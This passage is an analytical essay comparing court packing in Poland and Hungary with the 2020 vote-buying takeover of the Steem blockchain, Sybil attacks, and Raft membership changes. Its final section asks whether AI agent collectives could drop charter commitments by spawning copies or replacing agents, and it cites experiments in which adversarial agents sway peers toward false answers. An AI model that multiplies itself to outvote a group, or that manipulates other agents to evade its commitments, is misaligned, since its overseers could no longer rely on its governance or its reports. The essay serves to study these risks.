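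The judges cited the Tribunal's ruling of 3 December 2015 in support, although that ruling required the president to swear in validly elected judges without delay and rejected every other interpretation. Boy writes that the 2026 judges drew a "maybe" from a clear "no". In 2015 the Tribunal had also applied a different part of the constitution, the article that lets the Sejm choose the judges, while in 2026 it applied the much vaguer article on the president's general duties.

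The one respectable argument for the 2026 ruling is that a president may sometimes be right to wait before swearing in judges. In 2015 the Tribunal found that two of the five judges chosen that October had been elected invalidly, so a president who had sworn in all five immediately would have put two people on the bench unlawfully. But the 2026 ruling lets the president resolve such doubts, which the Tribunal had reserved for itself in 2015.

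Boy suspects that the judges wanted to strengthen Nawrocki before they lost their majority. This is speculation, but it would explain why the Tribunal gave away one of its own powers. A later majority could reverse a decision that particular judges were not validly elected, but reversing anything would be harder if the president could prevent that majority from forming.

### Seven older judges against three or eight

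The new judges would fill eight of the Tribunal's fifteen seats. The other seven belong to judges elected while Law and Justice was in power. Only Bentkowska, Szostek and Patyra have been admitted, so the earlier judges have a majority of 7 to 3. If Święczkowski admitted all eight new judges, the earlier judges would be outnumbered 8 to 7.

Nawrocki could have prevented the new judges from gaining a majority on the full Tribunal by keeping out only one, which would have produced a tie. Keeping out two would have left the older judges ahead by 7 to 6. Turning away five, as he did, matters more in smaller panels. If panels of five were drawn at random from the ten judges now admitted, the new judges would have a majority on about 8 per cent of them, compared with about 57 per cent if all fifteen judges were sitting. In practice, however, the Tribunal's president assigns the cases.

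Neither side had given way by the end of October. On 19 October, Święczkowski sent the eight judges' statement to the disciplinary officer to add to a case that Nawrocki had requested (Winogrodzki 2026, *Święczkowski reaguje na odpowiedź sędziów TK do Nawrockiego*). Waldemar Żurek, the justice minister, told the tabloid Super Express that the judges had a plan and that the state would support them, but he didn't say what the plan was (*Minister Żurek o Trybunale Konstytucyjnym*).

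Nawrocki has also rejected outside opinions, including the Venice Commission's. In a speech reported in Wprost's *Przytyk Nawrockiego wobec sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*, he said that the constitution's articles on the sources of law did not mention international tribunals or advisory commissions. His argument is correct for advisory opinions but weaker against the European Court of Human Rights, whose authority rests on a treaty that Poland ratified. The constitution counts ratified treaties among the sources of law.

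Former president Andrzej Duda has said that the Sejm's resolution binds the president, according to Interia's *Prezydent jest związany uchwałą* (2026). Yet in 2015 he himself did not swear in five elected judges, and for the first seven weeks of that dispute no later resolution had cancelled their election.

### Whether restoration is packing again

Marcin Szwed argued for replacing all the judges on a captured court in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Reset As the Only Choice*, published in June 2026, before Hungary's parliament passed its amendment. He drew mainly on Poland's experience. The Tribunal struck down the coalition's change to the law on the council that nominates judges, then ordered the coalition to stop when it tried to elect the council's members under the old law instead. The government then refused to carry out the Tribunal's rulings. As a result, Szwed argued, nobody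 could effectively review what the government did, and leaving the judges in place had protected neither the rule of law nor public trust in the court.

His main legal support is *Gyulumyan and Others v. Armenia*, a November 2023 decision of the European Court of Human Rights. After Armenia's 2018 revolution, a constitutional amendment replaced life tenure on the constitutional court with fixed terms and applied them to sitting judges, several of whom lost their posts. The Strasbourg court declared their complaints inadmissible. It considered that the reform was not aimed at those particular judges and was meant to make the constitutional court more independent. It also accepted that letting the judges challenge a constitutional amendment in court would have been difficult.

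Szwed concedes that Armenia had a stronger justification for cutting judges' tenure short. A country can hardly move from life tenure to fixed terms without doing so, whereas Hungarian and Polish judges already had fixed terms, and their opponents could have waited for those to end. He therefore argues that the replacement must be part of a wider reform that corrects the flaws that allowed the capture, above all in how judges are chosen, and that the government should involve the opposition.

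The Venice Commission had taken a stricter view in December 2024, when Poland's government proposed to replace all fifteen judges by constitutional amendment. It objected that twelve of them had been properly appointed and that the Sejm would soon be able to fill several seats anyway. It also warned that every future majority large enough to amend the constitution could replace the whole court too. The advice to wait for vacancies looked sensible at the time, but the Commission did not foresee that a new president would reject most of the judges the Sejm elected.

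The Hungarian Helsinki Committee argues that Hungary differs from Poland because Fidesz rewrote the nomination rules before it appointed any judges, whereas most of the Polish judges were appointed under rules that predated Law and Justice. It says parliament may be able to end a defective appointment by legislation, but removing judges for their conduct in office requires an individual hearing for each. The Committee acknowledges, however, that no European court had ever found that Hungary's Constitutional Court lacked independence, and that the Strasbourg court treated a complaint to the Constitutional Court as an effective remedy.

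Some organisations that had criticised Fidesz for years also criticised the Seventeenth Amendment. In June Human Rights Watch said the plans to remove Sulyok and the head of the Court "lack due process safeguards". Gizińska reports similar objections from the Helsinki Committee and from the Rule of Law Clinic at Central European University. They accepted the aim of undoing Fidesz's changes but opposed ending the president's term through a one-off amendment, because any later majority could do the same.

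Fidesz calls the changes political revenge. Hidvéghi argues that they were personal and retroactive, and that the government could have used the existing procedure for removing a president if Sulyok had broken the law. That procedure would have ended before the Constitutional Court, which Polt still headed, so Tisza had an obvious reason to avoid it. But any government that distrusted its judges could have given the same reason, including Orbán's in 2010.

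Sonnevend had defended the age limit in an article in May, before he became a judge. According to the Helsinki Committee's summary, he argued that Western European constitutional courts commonly have such a limit and that Fidesz had abolished Hungary's for political reasons, so restoring it would not amount to packing. His argument is persuasive on the rule but less so on its timing. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice condemned Fidesz's lower retirement age for ordinary judges because it was introduced too abruptly. Tisza gave the four constitutional judges seven weeks. The cases differ, since Fidesz had cut the age by eight years for a whole profession, but a transitional period of a year or two would have left Tisza much less open to the same criticism.

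Hende's removal is the hardest to defend as a general reform. Fidesz had changed the eligibility rules in 2024 so that he could join the Court, which gave Tisza a reason to question his appointment. But Tisza then removed him on a ground that removed no other judge. *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026), from the Croatian public broadcaster HRT, reported that critics likened the hurried election of Hende's successor, Sonnevend, to Orbán's methods. Magyar Nemzet's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új elnökét* (2026) objects that Sonnevend gained a seat after arguing that parliament could sometimes end judges' terms early. Sonnevend's support among the older judges suggests that they did not regard him as an intruder.

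### Applying the tests

Kosař and Šipulová's definition of packing fits the Hungarian changes fairly well. Parliament, which elects the judges, altered an existing court and broke up its majority, cutting the number of judges chosen by Fidesz alone from eleven to six. It is less clear whether parliament departed from constitutional norms, because it followed the correct procedure for changing the constitution. If those norms include the expectation that a judge will finish a fixed term, it did depart from them, and Hungary carried out a swap. Kosař and Šipulová accept that a response to earlier packing can be legitimate, so calling the changes packing does not settle whether Tisza was right.

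In Poland, the Sejm filled vacant seats by the ordinary procedure, which is not court packing. Leaving seats empty until March 2026 is closer to packing, as a mild form of emptying. Nawrocki's refusal to receive judges' oaths resembles the US Senate's refusal to consider Obama's nominee in 2016. His refusal does not fit Kosař and Šipulová's definition of court packing neatly, because it kept an old majority in place instead of creating a new one.

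Dixon and Landau's idea of abusive judicial review suggests a different test, based on how replacing judges affects the minimum conditions of democracy. The question would be whether the change makes it easier or harder to challenge the government in court and to vote it out. Restoring the Court's power over budget and tax laws makes a legal challenge easier. Barring 22 opposition members from re-election could make it harder to vote the government out, although it is not a change to the Court. The capture of Hungary's Court had mattered most in cases about political competition, so the new bench's first rulings on laws that disadvantage Fidesz will be better evidence of its independence than how its members came to office.

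The Polish ruling, K 3/26, does badly by this test because it let a president aligned with the defeated party decide which of the judges elected by the Sejm could sit, and those judges would have formed the majority.

### Rules against recapture

If Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in 2030, it could nominate and elect judges by itself, just as Tisza has done. Shorter terms and a president chosen by the judges would slow it down, but it could abolish both.

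The Helsinki Committee suggests returning to a nominating committee on which government and opposition have equal weight, requiring a four-fifths vote of parliament to elect a judge, or both. A four-fifths vote would take 160 of the 199 members. Members outside Fidesz would be 13 votes short even if they all supported a candidate, so Tisza would have to negotiate with Fidesz over every seat.

Fidesz could then refuse. It boycotted the committee hearing on Sonnevend's nomination, and a party that expects to return to power may prefer an empty seat to a compromise. If six of the fifteen seats fell vacant and the quorum stayed at ten, the full court could no longer decide cases. If the judges' nine-year terms were spread evenly, six seats would fall vacant in less than four years.

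To prevent this, the Committee proposes lowering the threshold to two thirds after two failed rounds. This would keep the court working but remove most of the protection. A government with between two thirds and four fifths of the seats could wait out two rounds and then elect its candidate alone. A government with less than two thirds would have needed opposition votes under the old rule anyway. The four-fifths requirement would therefore add little beyond some delay and publicity, unless the opposition also had an equal say in nominations.

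Other ways of breaking a deadlock also favour somebody. If judges stay until parliament elects a successor, the party that chose them gains by blocking a replacement. If a different institution fills the seat, the outcome depends on who controls it. In Poland, Senator Kazimierz Michał Ujazdowski has proposed dividing the election of judges between the Sejm, the Senate and the president. This would have given both camps some seats in 2026, but not between 2015 and 2019, when Law and Justice controlled all three. Involving more institutions can also create new ways to block judges. In Poland, even the president's ceremonial role in the judges' oath gave Nawrocki a chance to do so.

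Some proposals avoid this problem by bringing in people who do not answer to a party. The Helsinki Committee mentions letting law schools, the Academy of Sciences and the judiciary nominate some candidates, and excluding anyone who has sat in parliament in the previous four years. Before he became president, Baka suggested that the members of a new bench draw lots so that half of them served only half a term. Vacancies would then come in two batches, and a party would probably have to win more than one election to choose every judge.

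A party with two thirds of the seats could change any of these rules unless the constitution made them harder to change. Tisza has promised a new constitution after wide public consultation, and could use it to raise the threshold for amendments. But if it did so without Fidesz's agreement, it would be using a temporary majority to bind its successors, which is what it accuses Fidesz of doing with the two-thirds laws.

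## Blockchains: bodies whose voting power can be bought or created

El Salvador's Assembly replaced five constitutional judges in one evening, but it needed a two-thirds majority to do so. On 2 March 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun used bought and borrowed votes to replace all twenty elected operators of Steem, a blockchain, in less than an hour. The new operators then repealed a rule that their predecessors had adopted against him. On a blockchain governed this way, anyone with enough money can buy votes. If the members are only accounts on a network, one person may also be able to create as many as he likes.

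### Elections without terms of office

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. On Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, computers compete to solve puzzles, and the winner decides which transactions to add next and in what order. This method limits the network to about seven transactions a second. Steem, launched in March 2016, used a faster system called delegated proof of stake, in which owners of the chain's coins elect a small committee of operators. The operators take turns adding blocks of transactions, one every three seconds. Steem's best-known application was Steemit, a blogging site that paid popular authors in coins.

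*How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the elections work. A holder locks up coins to gain voting power and can vote for up to 30 candidates, each of whom receives the full weight of those coins. Holders can also hand their votes to a proxy. The 20 candidates with the most votes hold seats, and a 21st seat rotates among the runners-up. If 17 of these 21 operators agree, they can change the software that sets the chain's rules, block an account or even reverse a transaction.

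Operators have no fixed term. The ranking changes whenever somebody votes or locks coins, so an operator can lose a seat within minutes. Owners can vote with their coins as soon as they lock them, but can withdraw them only in instalments over thirteen weeks. The delay therefore restrains people who want to leave after an election, but doesn't slow a newcomer who wants to win one.

Weeks before the takeover, Li and Palanisamy's *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) reported that supporters considered this system less centralised than Bitcoin's, where a few large pools of puzzle-solvers dominate.

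### Forty-four minutes on Steem

Steemit Inc., the company that launched Steem, kept a stock of coins for itself from the start. Li and colleagues put it at about 20 per cent of the supply, while *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations run by token votes, gives 30 per cent. The company had promised not to vote with these coins. In early 2020 Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON, bought the company and its coins. He had made no such promise. The operators responded by changing the software so that five accounts holding the coins could neither vote with them nor transfer them.

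Li and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from the chain's records. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts locked coins worth $7,469,573. These three and six others handed their votes to a single proxy. Over the next 8 minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had had almost no support, and all 20 won seats. The old operators had lost hardly any votes, but each fell 20 places in the ranking. In the last 9 minutes, the new committee lifted the freeze, and the company immediately used its released coins to vote for that committee.

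The company's own coins were frozen, so the votes for the first step had to come from elsewhere. Observers at the time traced them to three large exchanges, businesses that hold coins on behalf of customers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said the exchanges had apparently voted with their depositors' funds. An exchange that does this controls the votes, but its customers bear most of the loss if the coins fall in value. This weakens the usual defence of coin voting, which is that people who own a large part of a chain will not want to damage it.

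In Kosař and Šipulová's terms this was a swap, since the committee stayed the same size and all its elected members changed. It also resembles South Africa in 1955 and 1956, where Strijdom changed who sat in the Senate and then met the two-thirds requirement by the correct procedure. But Strijdom first had to pass a law to remake the Senate, while Sun could get his operators elected without changing any rule, because the admission rule already gave the seats to whoever brought the most coins.

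Each side could accuse the other of breaking faith. The operators had changed who could vote in their own election and had taken voting rights away from coins that Sun had lawfully bought but not yet voted with. They could reply that they were only writing an old promise into the software. That reply has force, but the promise had been weak, because until the sale only the company's word had kept a fifth of the coins out of elections. After the freeze, a new committee could still restore the coins' voting rights with the votes of 17 operators, the same number the old committee had needed to remove them.

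### Why a high threshold gave so little protection

An attacker needs 17 of the 20 elected seats to change Steem's rules, so the defenders can block a change by holding 4. Li and colleagues model this as a game in which the defenders distribute their votes first and the attacker responds after seeing those votes on the chain.

Suppose the defenders have 100 coins. Each coin counts in full for up to 30 candidates, so they can give 100 votes to each of 4 candidates. An attacker with 100 coins can give 100 votes to each of 17 candidates, and the model lets him win ties. The threshold of 17 does not make the attack more expensive, because the same coins would win him 11 seats or 20.

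Now suppose each coin counts only once. The defenders put 25 coins behind each of 4 candidates. The attacker has to put 25 behind each of 17, which takes 425. In general, if the committee has *n* seats and a change needs *t* approvals, the attacker needs

*t* / (*n* − *t* + 1)

times as many coins as the defenders. The ratio is 17/4, or 4.25, for Steem and 15/7, or about 2.14, for EOSIO, a similar blockchain where 15 of 21 operators must approve a change. Li and colleagues prove that allowing several votes per coin does no harm as long as the limit is no higher than the number of seats the defenders need, which is four on Steem. Jeong (2020), in *Centralized Decentralization*, likewise found that fewer votes per account make a takeover more expensive, but only up to a point.

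The model assumes that the defenders are organised, but Steem's were not before the takeover. Li and colleagues found that more than half of the 67,605 Steem accounts they examined consistently voted for fewer than three candidates. Sun's proxy used 20 votes against people who mostly used one or two. In a simulation based on these records, Steem was hardest to take over when each holder had one vote. EOSIO was hardest to take over when each had 30, because its voters' preferences were so scattered that fewer votes would also have weakened the leading candidates. These results depend on a guess that voters with fewer votes would drop their newest choices first.

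Steem's holders organised after they had lost. A well-known member urged them to use all 30 of their votes on the candidates then ranked from 22nd to 42nd, or to make him their proxy. Within a day the chain recorded nearly 40,000 votes and proxy appointments, about a hundred times the usual number. Ten days later all the recommended candidates were among the top 25. Four seats would have let the holders block further changes, but they needed seventeen to restore the freeze. Sun could also now vote with the company's coins.

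EOSIO's operators faced a similar threat in December 2021, when the company behind the chain planned to transfer its founding coins to another firm. The operators stopped the transfer and kept their seats. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. The stake was also smaller, at only about 6 per cent of the supply, which probably helped.

Attackers have taken over smaller organisations for less money. In 2021, according to *SoK*, an attacker bought 4 per cent of Yuan Finance's voting tokens and used them to pass a proposal that gave the attacker control of its governance. The same year, somebody tried to take over Venus, a lending service, by offering supporters of the takeover proposal tokens worth $29 million. Bribing judges is a crime almost everywhere, whereas many token systems have no rule against paying for votes.

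### Leaving for Hive

On 20 March 2020 the old operators started a copy of the chain, called Hive. It kept Steem's whole history up to that day but left out the company's founding coins. Other holders therefore had the same balance on both chains, but Sun did not have his largest block of votes on Hive.

A later study, *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), compared who ran the two chains. Of the 27 leading operators on Hive, only two stopped producing blocks after the takeover. On Steem, all the operators who had run the committee were gone within two months, and only one of the 20 who replaced them had produced a block before. Over the following year, Steem produced 136,544 fewer blocks than Hive, about 360 a day out of a possible 28,800, which suggests that the new operators missed more of their turns. After the takeover, voting power was more widely spread on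 Hive than on Steem, but less widely than it had been on Steem before the takeover.

Citizens under a captured court mostly lack this option. They can emigrate, but they cannot copy the state, with its land registry, its army and everyone's property intact, and leave out the faction that captured the court. Software and records are easy to copy, and blockchain communities have split this way several times. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) lists Hive alongside Bitcoin Cash and Ethereum Classic, which came out of disputes over Bitcoin and Ethereum.

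Copying the record is easier than getting people to move to the copy. Li and Palanisamy had pointed out in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) that a copy of Steem would not be recognised unless most stakeholders moved to it. Hive overcame this obstacle because its operators and many users were already angry and organised. They might never have left together if the takeover had been slower, replacing one operator a month. Those who moved kept the old rules on Hive, but they gave up the original chain and did not restore the rules there.

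### One party with many identities

Votes in Steem's elections were weighted by coins, so Sun's side gained no extra votes by opening extra accounts. But according to Li and colleagues, he controlled all the accounts that won the twenty seats. *Decentralized Applications* (2018) had described the difficulty of getting elected as this system's barrier against forged identities, and noted critics' doubts about who the operators really were. The takeover proved the critics right. A rule requiring 17 approvals is meant to ensure that 17 people have to be persuaded, but Sun could supply all 17 approvals himself.

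Computer scientists call this kind of deception a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence over a system by presenting many identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) set out when a network can prevent it. He assumed that participants know each other only through messages, with no direct physical links and no trusted authority to confirm identities. His other assumptions favour the defenders, since every message arrives within a limited time and participants can use unbreakable encryption. In his model, an honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one may do anything its resources allow.

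Under these conditions, a participant can test whether two identities are separate only by setting tasks that a single party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once or storing two large sets of data. Otherwise it has to trust identities that others have vouched for. Douceur proved four results about these methods:

- The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with 50 times that participant's resources can therefore pass as 50 participants.
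- If the tests take place at different times, an attacker can reuse the same computer for each and pass as any number of participants.
- If a newcomer needs *q* existing identities to vouch for it, a group of *q* attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of false ones. A smaller group with enough resources can do the same.
- If honest participants do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can gain several identities. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers required, it can gain 20, by presenting a different identity to each group of five.

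So without an authority, a network is safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur proved that attacks succeed when these conditions fail. He also argued persuasively, but did not prove, that large networks cannot meet them in practice. His argument does not apply to a small group whose members have met in person, or to a court whose judges everyone can count.

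### What each defence gives up

Requiring resources for each identity limits how many an attacker can control. Bitcoin's puzzles tie influence to computing power, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting one computer into a thousand identities. The requirement must be ongoing, because an attacker who has to meet it only on entry can build up identities one at a time. Honest participants must then keep spending resources too, and a rich attacker still gets more influence than a poor member.

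Weighting votes by stake avoids wasting computing power but gives up equality between members. It also lets outsiders take control by buying voting power or borrowing it from inattentive holders. Steem could have reduced this danger by making holders wait a few weeks before voting with newly locked coins. The operators would then have seen the attack coming, although a patient buyer could still have won.

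*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls certification by a trusted authority the only method with the potential to stop Sybil attacks completely. Someone must ensure, usually by hand or in person, that each person receives exactly one certificate, and must cancel lost or stolen certificates. This is slow and expensive for a large network, and members lose their anonymity, at least to the authority. A party that captures the authority also controls admission. It can invent supporters or refuse opponents, much as the Polish president kept elected judges out by not receiving their oaths.

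Some systems depend on such an authority even though their designers did not intend it. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. He warned that a change to internet addresses, planned for privacy reasons, would remove much of the protection this gave.

### Joint consensus

Changing a group's members can also cause trouble even when nobody is trying to cheat. Companies often keep important data on several servers that must all record the same decisions in the same order, even if some of them break down. In Raft, a widely used method for this, the servers elect a leader, and a decision becomes final once a majority of servers have stored it. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) explains why replacing or adding servers is dangerous.

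Suppose a group of three servers, A, B and C, grows to five by adding D and E. The update cannot reach every server at the same instant, so A and B may briefly count three members while C, D and E count five. A and B are a majority of three, and C, D and E are a majority of five, so each set can elect its own leader. The two leaders can then record contradictory decisions that both appear valid.

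Raft prevents this with a transitional stage called joint consensus, during which every decision needs a majority of the old group and, separately, a majority of the new one. In the example, it needs two of A, B and C, and also three of all five. A and B alone now fall short in the new group. C, D and E fall short in the old one, where they have only C. The change goes through in steps:

1. D and E join without votes and copy the existing record.
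2. The leader records the joint arrangement and sends it to the other servers. Each server follows it as soon as it has stored it, and the entry becomes final once a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one have done so.
3. The leader records the new group of five, and a majority of the five stores that entry.
4. From then on the old group has no separate say.

The old group and the new one can never both have the power to decide alone at the same time. This works because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and an honest server will not vote for two leaders in the same election.

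A dishonest server might vote twice. Under the joint rule, A, C and D can elect a leader because they include two of the old three servers and three of the five. B, C and E can elect one for the same reason. Only C belongs to both sets, so if C votes twice, the group has two leaders. Ongaro and Ousterhout designed Raft for servers that may crash or lose messages, and they explicitly exclude dishonest ones.

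Raft also cannot detect whether the same party controls both D and E. If one party does, it needs only one more server to control the enlarged group. The old majority's agreement does not protect against this, because Raft servers do not check whether a change is wise. Each server stores any correctly formed entry from the leader, so a majority shows only that enough servers have received the change.

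A body whose members exercise judgment could adopt a stronger version that requires a majority of existing members to approve each newcomer. Steem's old operators would have refused Sun's twenty candidates. But in Poland, the same rule would have let the seven judges remaining from Law and Justice's time in government keep out all eight newly elected judges.

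## Whether an AI collective could shed commitments by spawning or replacing agents

Companies increasingly automate work with several AI agents instead of one, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues note in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026). Each agent is a language model that can act through software tools. An orchestrator reads the user's request and briefs subagents, which it may create itself, and another agent merges their proposals into a decision. If a collective like this voted under a charter, its members or operators might be able to drop the charter by changing who votes, as Strijdom did to end the Cape franchise. Starting another copy of a program can take seconds, whereas Strijdom needed an Act of Parliament to create 41 senators.

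Researchers have tested parts of this possibility, such as whether a few determined agents can sway a group and whether agents pass on their instructions when they brief other agents. The agents in these experiments had no charter to vote on, so the results are only indirect evidence.

### What it means for a group to hold a commitment

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some organised groups are agents in their own right. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. A company, a court or a robot can meet these conditions. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot.

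List argues that group agents are real because social scientists need them to explain behaviour. Economists treat firms as having aims, and international relations theorists treat states the same way. If nobody can explain a group's behaviour without ascribing aims to it, that is a provisional reason to think it has them. Pedestrians on a street fail this test. List thinks workers on strike fail it too, because the individual workers are still the ones acting. A group can remain an agent even when its members disagree deeply about its aims.

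Sharing a server therefore isn't enough to make AI agents a collective, though they might become one without anybody planning it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the worry that several simple systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member.

A group can also hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three agents must decide whether a grant meets their charter, which requires it to be lawful, affordable and useful. Each agent doubts a different condition, so all three think the grant should fail. But if they vote on the conditions one at a time, each passes by 2 votes to 1, and the group approves the grant. List concludes from such results that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes as a whole, not issue by issue. This also makes the effect of replacing a member harder to predict. If the agent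 that doubts the grant is lawful is replaced by one that doubts it is affordable, affordability fails by 2 votes to 1 and the group rejects the grant, although all three agents think it should fail, as before.

On one of the two main views, a group's commitment lies in its rules and records, such as its charter, past decisions and voting method, so it survives when members leave. This fits List and Pettit's emphasis on organisational structure. On the other, the commitment lies in what the members are disposed to do. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a tradition in which people can speak of a group's intentions only "as if" it had them. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals align their intentions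 with each other.

The US equal protection clause partly supports both views. Its unchanged text determined what the two sides had to argue about, but the judges decided whether states could segregate. List's third condition favours the members' view on whether a commitment is still in force, because a clause that no longer affects what a group does is hardly one of its aims. But records may matter more to AI agents than to judges, because a new judge arrives with decades of legal training, while a new agent may know nothing about the collective beyond what is in its instructions and files.

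The two views also differ on what happens when a packed collective votes to drop its charter. On the first view, the group has changed its mind by its own procedure, much as the majority in *Collins* held that South Africa's Parliament had done. On the second, new members have taken over the old group's name. Neither view settles whether the change was legitimate, but if the first is right, it is urgent to protect the admission rule as strongly as the charter.

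### Nine agents and a charter

In an AI collective, spawning new agents is like expanding a court, shutting agents down is like emptying it, and changing an agent's model or instructions is like swapping its judges. Suppose nine agents decide by simple majority, and six support the charter while three oppose it. The table gives the votes for and against the charter after various changes. In the last column, each original agent shares one vote with all its copies.

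| Change | One vote per agent | One vote per line of descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 to 3 | 6 to 3 |
| One opponent makes four copies of itself | 6 to 7 | 6 to 3 |
| Every agent makes one copy of itself | 12 to 6 | 6 to 3 |
| The operator shuts down four supporters | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The operator gives two supporters new instructions | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| All nine run on one model, and an update turns it against the charter | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 |

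Copying changes the result only when it is uneven. If every agent may copy itself but opponents do so faster, they eventually win. Suppose one opponent and all its copies double each round, while nobody else makes copies. They number two after one round, four after two and eight after three. With the other two opponents, they tie the six supporters in the second round and win by 10 to 6 in the third. If the supporters respond by copying themselves, the side with more computing power wins, so one vote per agent turns into something close to the coin-weighted voting on Steem.

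Giving each line of descent one vote stops agents from adding votes by spawning more agents, but it doesn't stop anyone from deleting agents or changing their instructions. The rule also needs a definition of descent. An exact copy clearly belongs to the same line as the original. But if an opponent of a commitment starts a new agent on a different model and writes its instructions, the collective could count that agent as the opponent's descendant or as a new line with its own vote. Counting it as a new line would again let opponents add votes by creating agents.

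The last row of the table shows why counting agents can be misleading. Suppose all nine agents support the charter, and each has a 10 per cent chance of turning against it after a change in its circumstances. If they turn independently, the chance that five or more do so is about 0.09 per cent. If they always turn together, it is 10 per cent. For agents that run on the same model but have different instructions, the chance would probably be somewhere in between. A majority of nine such agents is much weaker evidence of considered agreement than a majority of nine judges who reached their views separately.

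### Copies and the right to vote

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) reached a similar problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* while considering how democracies should treat digital minds that might deserve moral consideration. They imagine that people could make exact duplicates of themselves, and expect that societies would then change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change is to make the creator and the duplicates share a single vote.

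They argue from consistency that if we would accept such a rule for humans who could copy themselves, applying it to digital minds is not unfair discrimination. The later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

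The rule may be unfair to the copies if they have interests of their own. Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. A copy that has lived separately for years might reasonably object to having a tenth of a vote because its creator made nine duplicates. Bostrom and Shulman answer that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect. They suggest that a state could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. Deterring the creator is a good reason for such a limit, but the limit penalizes the copies for what the creator did.

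Most of this difficulty disappears for an ordinary collective of software agents, because a vote there is a way to reach decisions and need not be a right. The designers can give votes to roles, lines of descent or human users, as long as this serves the collective's purpose. But if some agents came to have moral claims, a voting rule adopted for convenience might become hard to defend.

Designers could also tie votes to people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital certificates that let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each service, so even a service and the issuer working together cannot trace the holder's activity. The scheme relies on the paper's claim that AI cannot pass as a person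 in the physical world or break advanced cryptography.

These credentials defend against Sybil attacks by machines posing as people. They cannot show that two AI agents are separate, but a collective could use them to give one vote to each human user rather than each agent. This would suit agents that represent different people, such as negotiating assistants, but not a team of agents that all work for one company. Each issuer also limits a person only to one of its own credentials, so a collective that accepted credentials from five issuers might have to stop one person from using five of them.

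### Whether added agents sway a group

Counting votes is not enough to predict the effect of packing, because new members may also persuade or pressure existing ones. The experiments that measure this most directly use a naming game. In each round, two agents each choose a word from a list and try to match. After enough rounds, the whole population settles on one word. The researchers then introduce committed agents, which always use a rival word, and look for the smallest share that can overturn the convention.

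*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used simulations with four open-weight models and a mathematical model of large populations to estimate the share of committed agents needed to replace an established word with another. The share depended heavily on which word was established. In populations running a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair of words, the thresholds were 21 and 29 per cent. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and others survived any number of them.

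At these thresholds, an attacker would have to add 31 committed agents to a population of 1,000 with an established convention in the easiest direction, and over 1,700 in the hardest. A group that could not replace a convention directly could sometimes do so in two steps, by way of a third word, but fewer than 10 per cent of two-step routes needed a smaller total of committed agents than the direct change.

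*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a single run, chosen for illustration, in which six committed agents in a population of 24 overturned an established name within 162 interactions. The share of committed agents needed to do this could be estimated for only seven of the twelve models tested, and for all seven it fell outside the range of 21 to 25 per cent found in human groups. So findings about people are a poor guide to how many agents it takes to change a collective's habits.

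A naming convention is also much easier to give up than a charter. The agents' only reason to prefer one word to another is that others use it, and no rule makes some changes harder than others. These results are most relevant to a collective's unwritten practices, including how it usually interprets vague terms in its charter.

Experiments on factual questions suggest that the number of agents on each side matters, but less than whether an adversary is present at all. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), groups of ten agents discussed questions in a chat. Without an adversary, on average 0.6 per cent of final private answers were the false one. One adversary arguing for the false answer raised this to 44.8 per cent, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent. Most of the increase came from the first adversary, partly because honest agents repeated its claims. Adding honest agents helped only a little.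 On the same questions, 39.3 per cent of the honest agents in a group of ten ended up with the false answer, compared with 45.6 per cent of those that faced the adversary alone. The agents endorsed the false answer in public far less often than they held it in private, so a public vote could have understated how many believed it.

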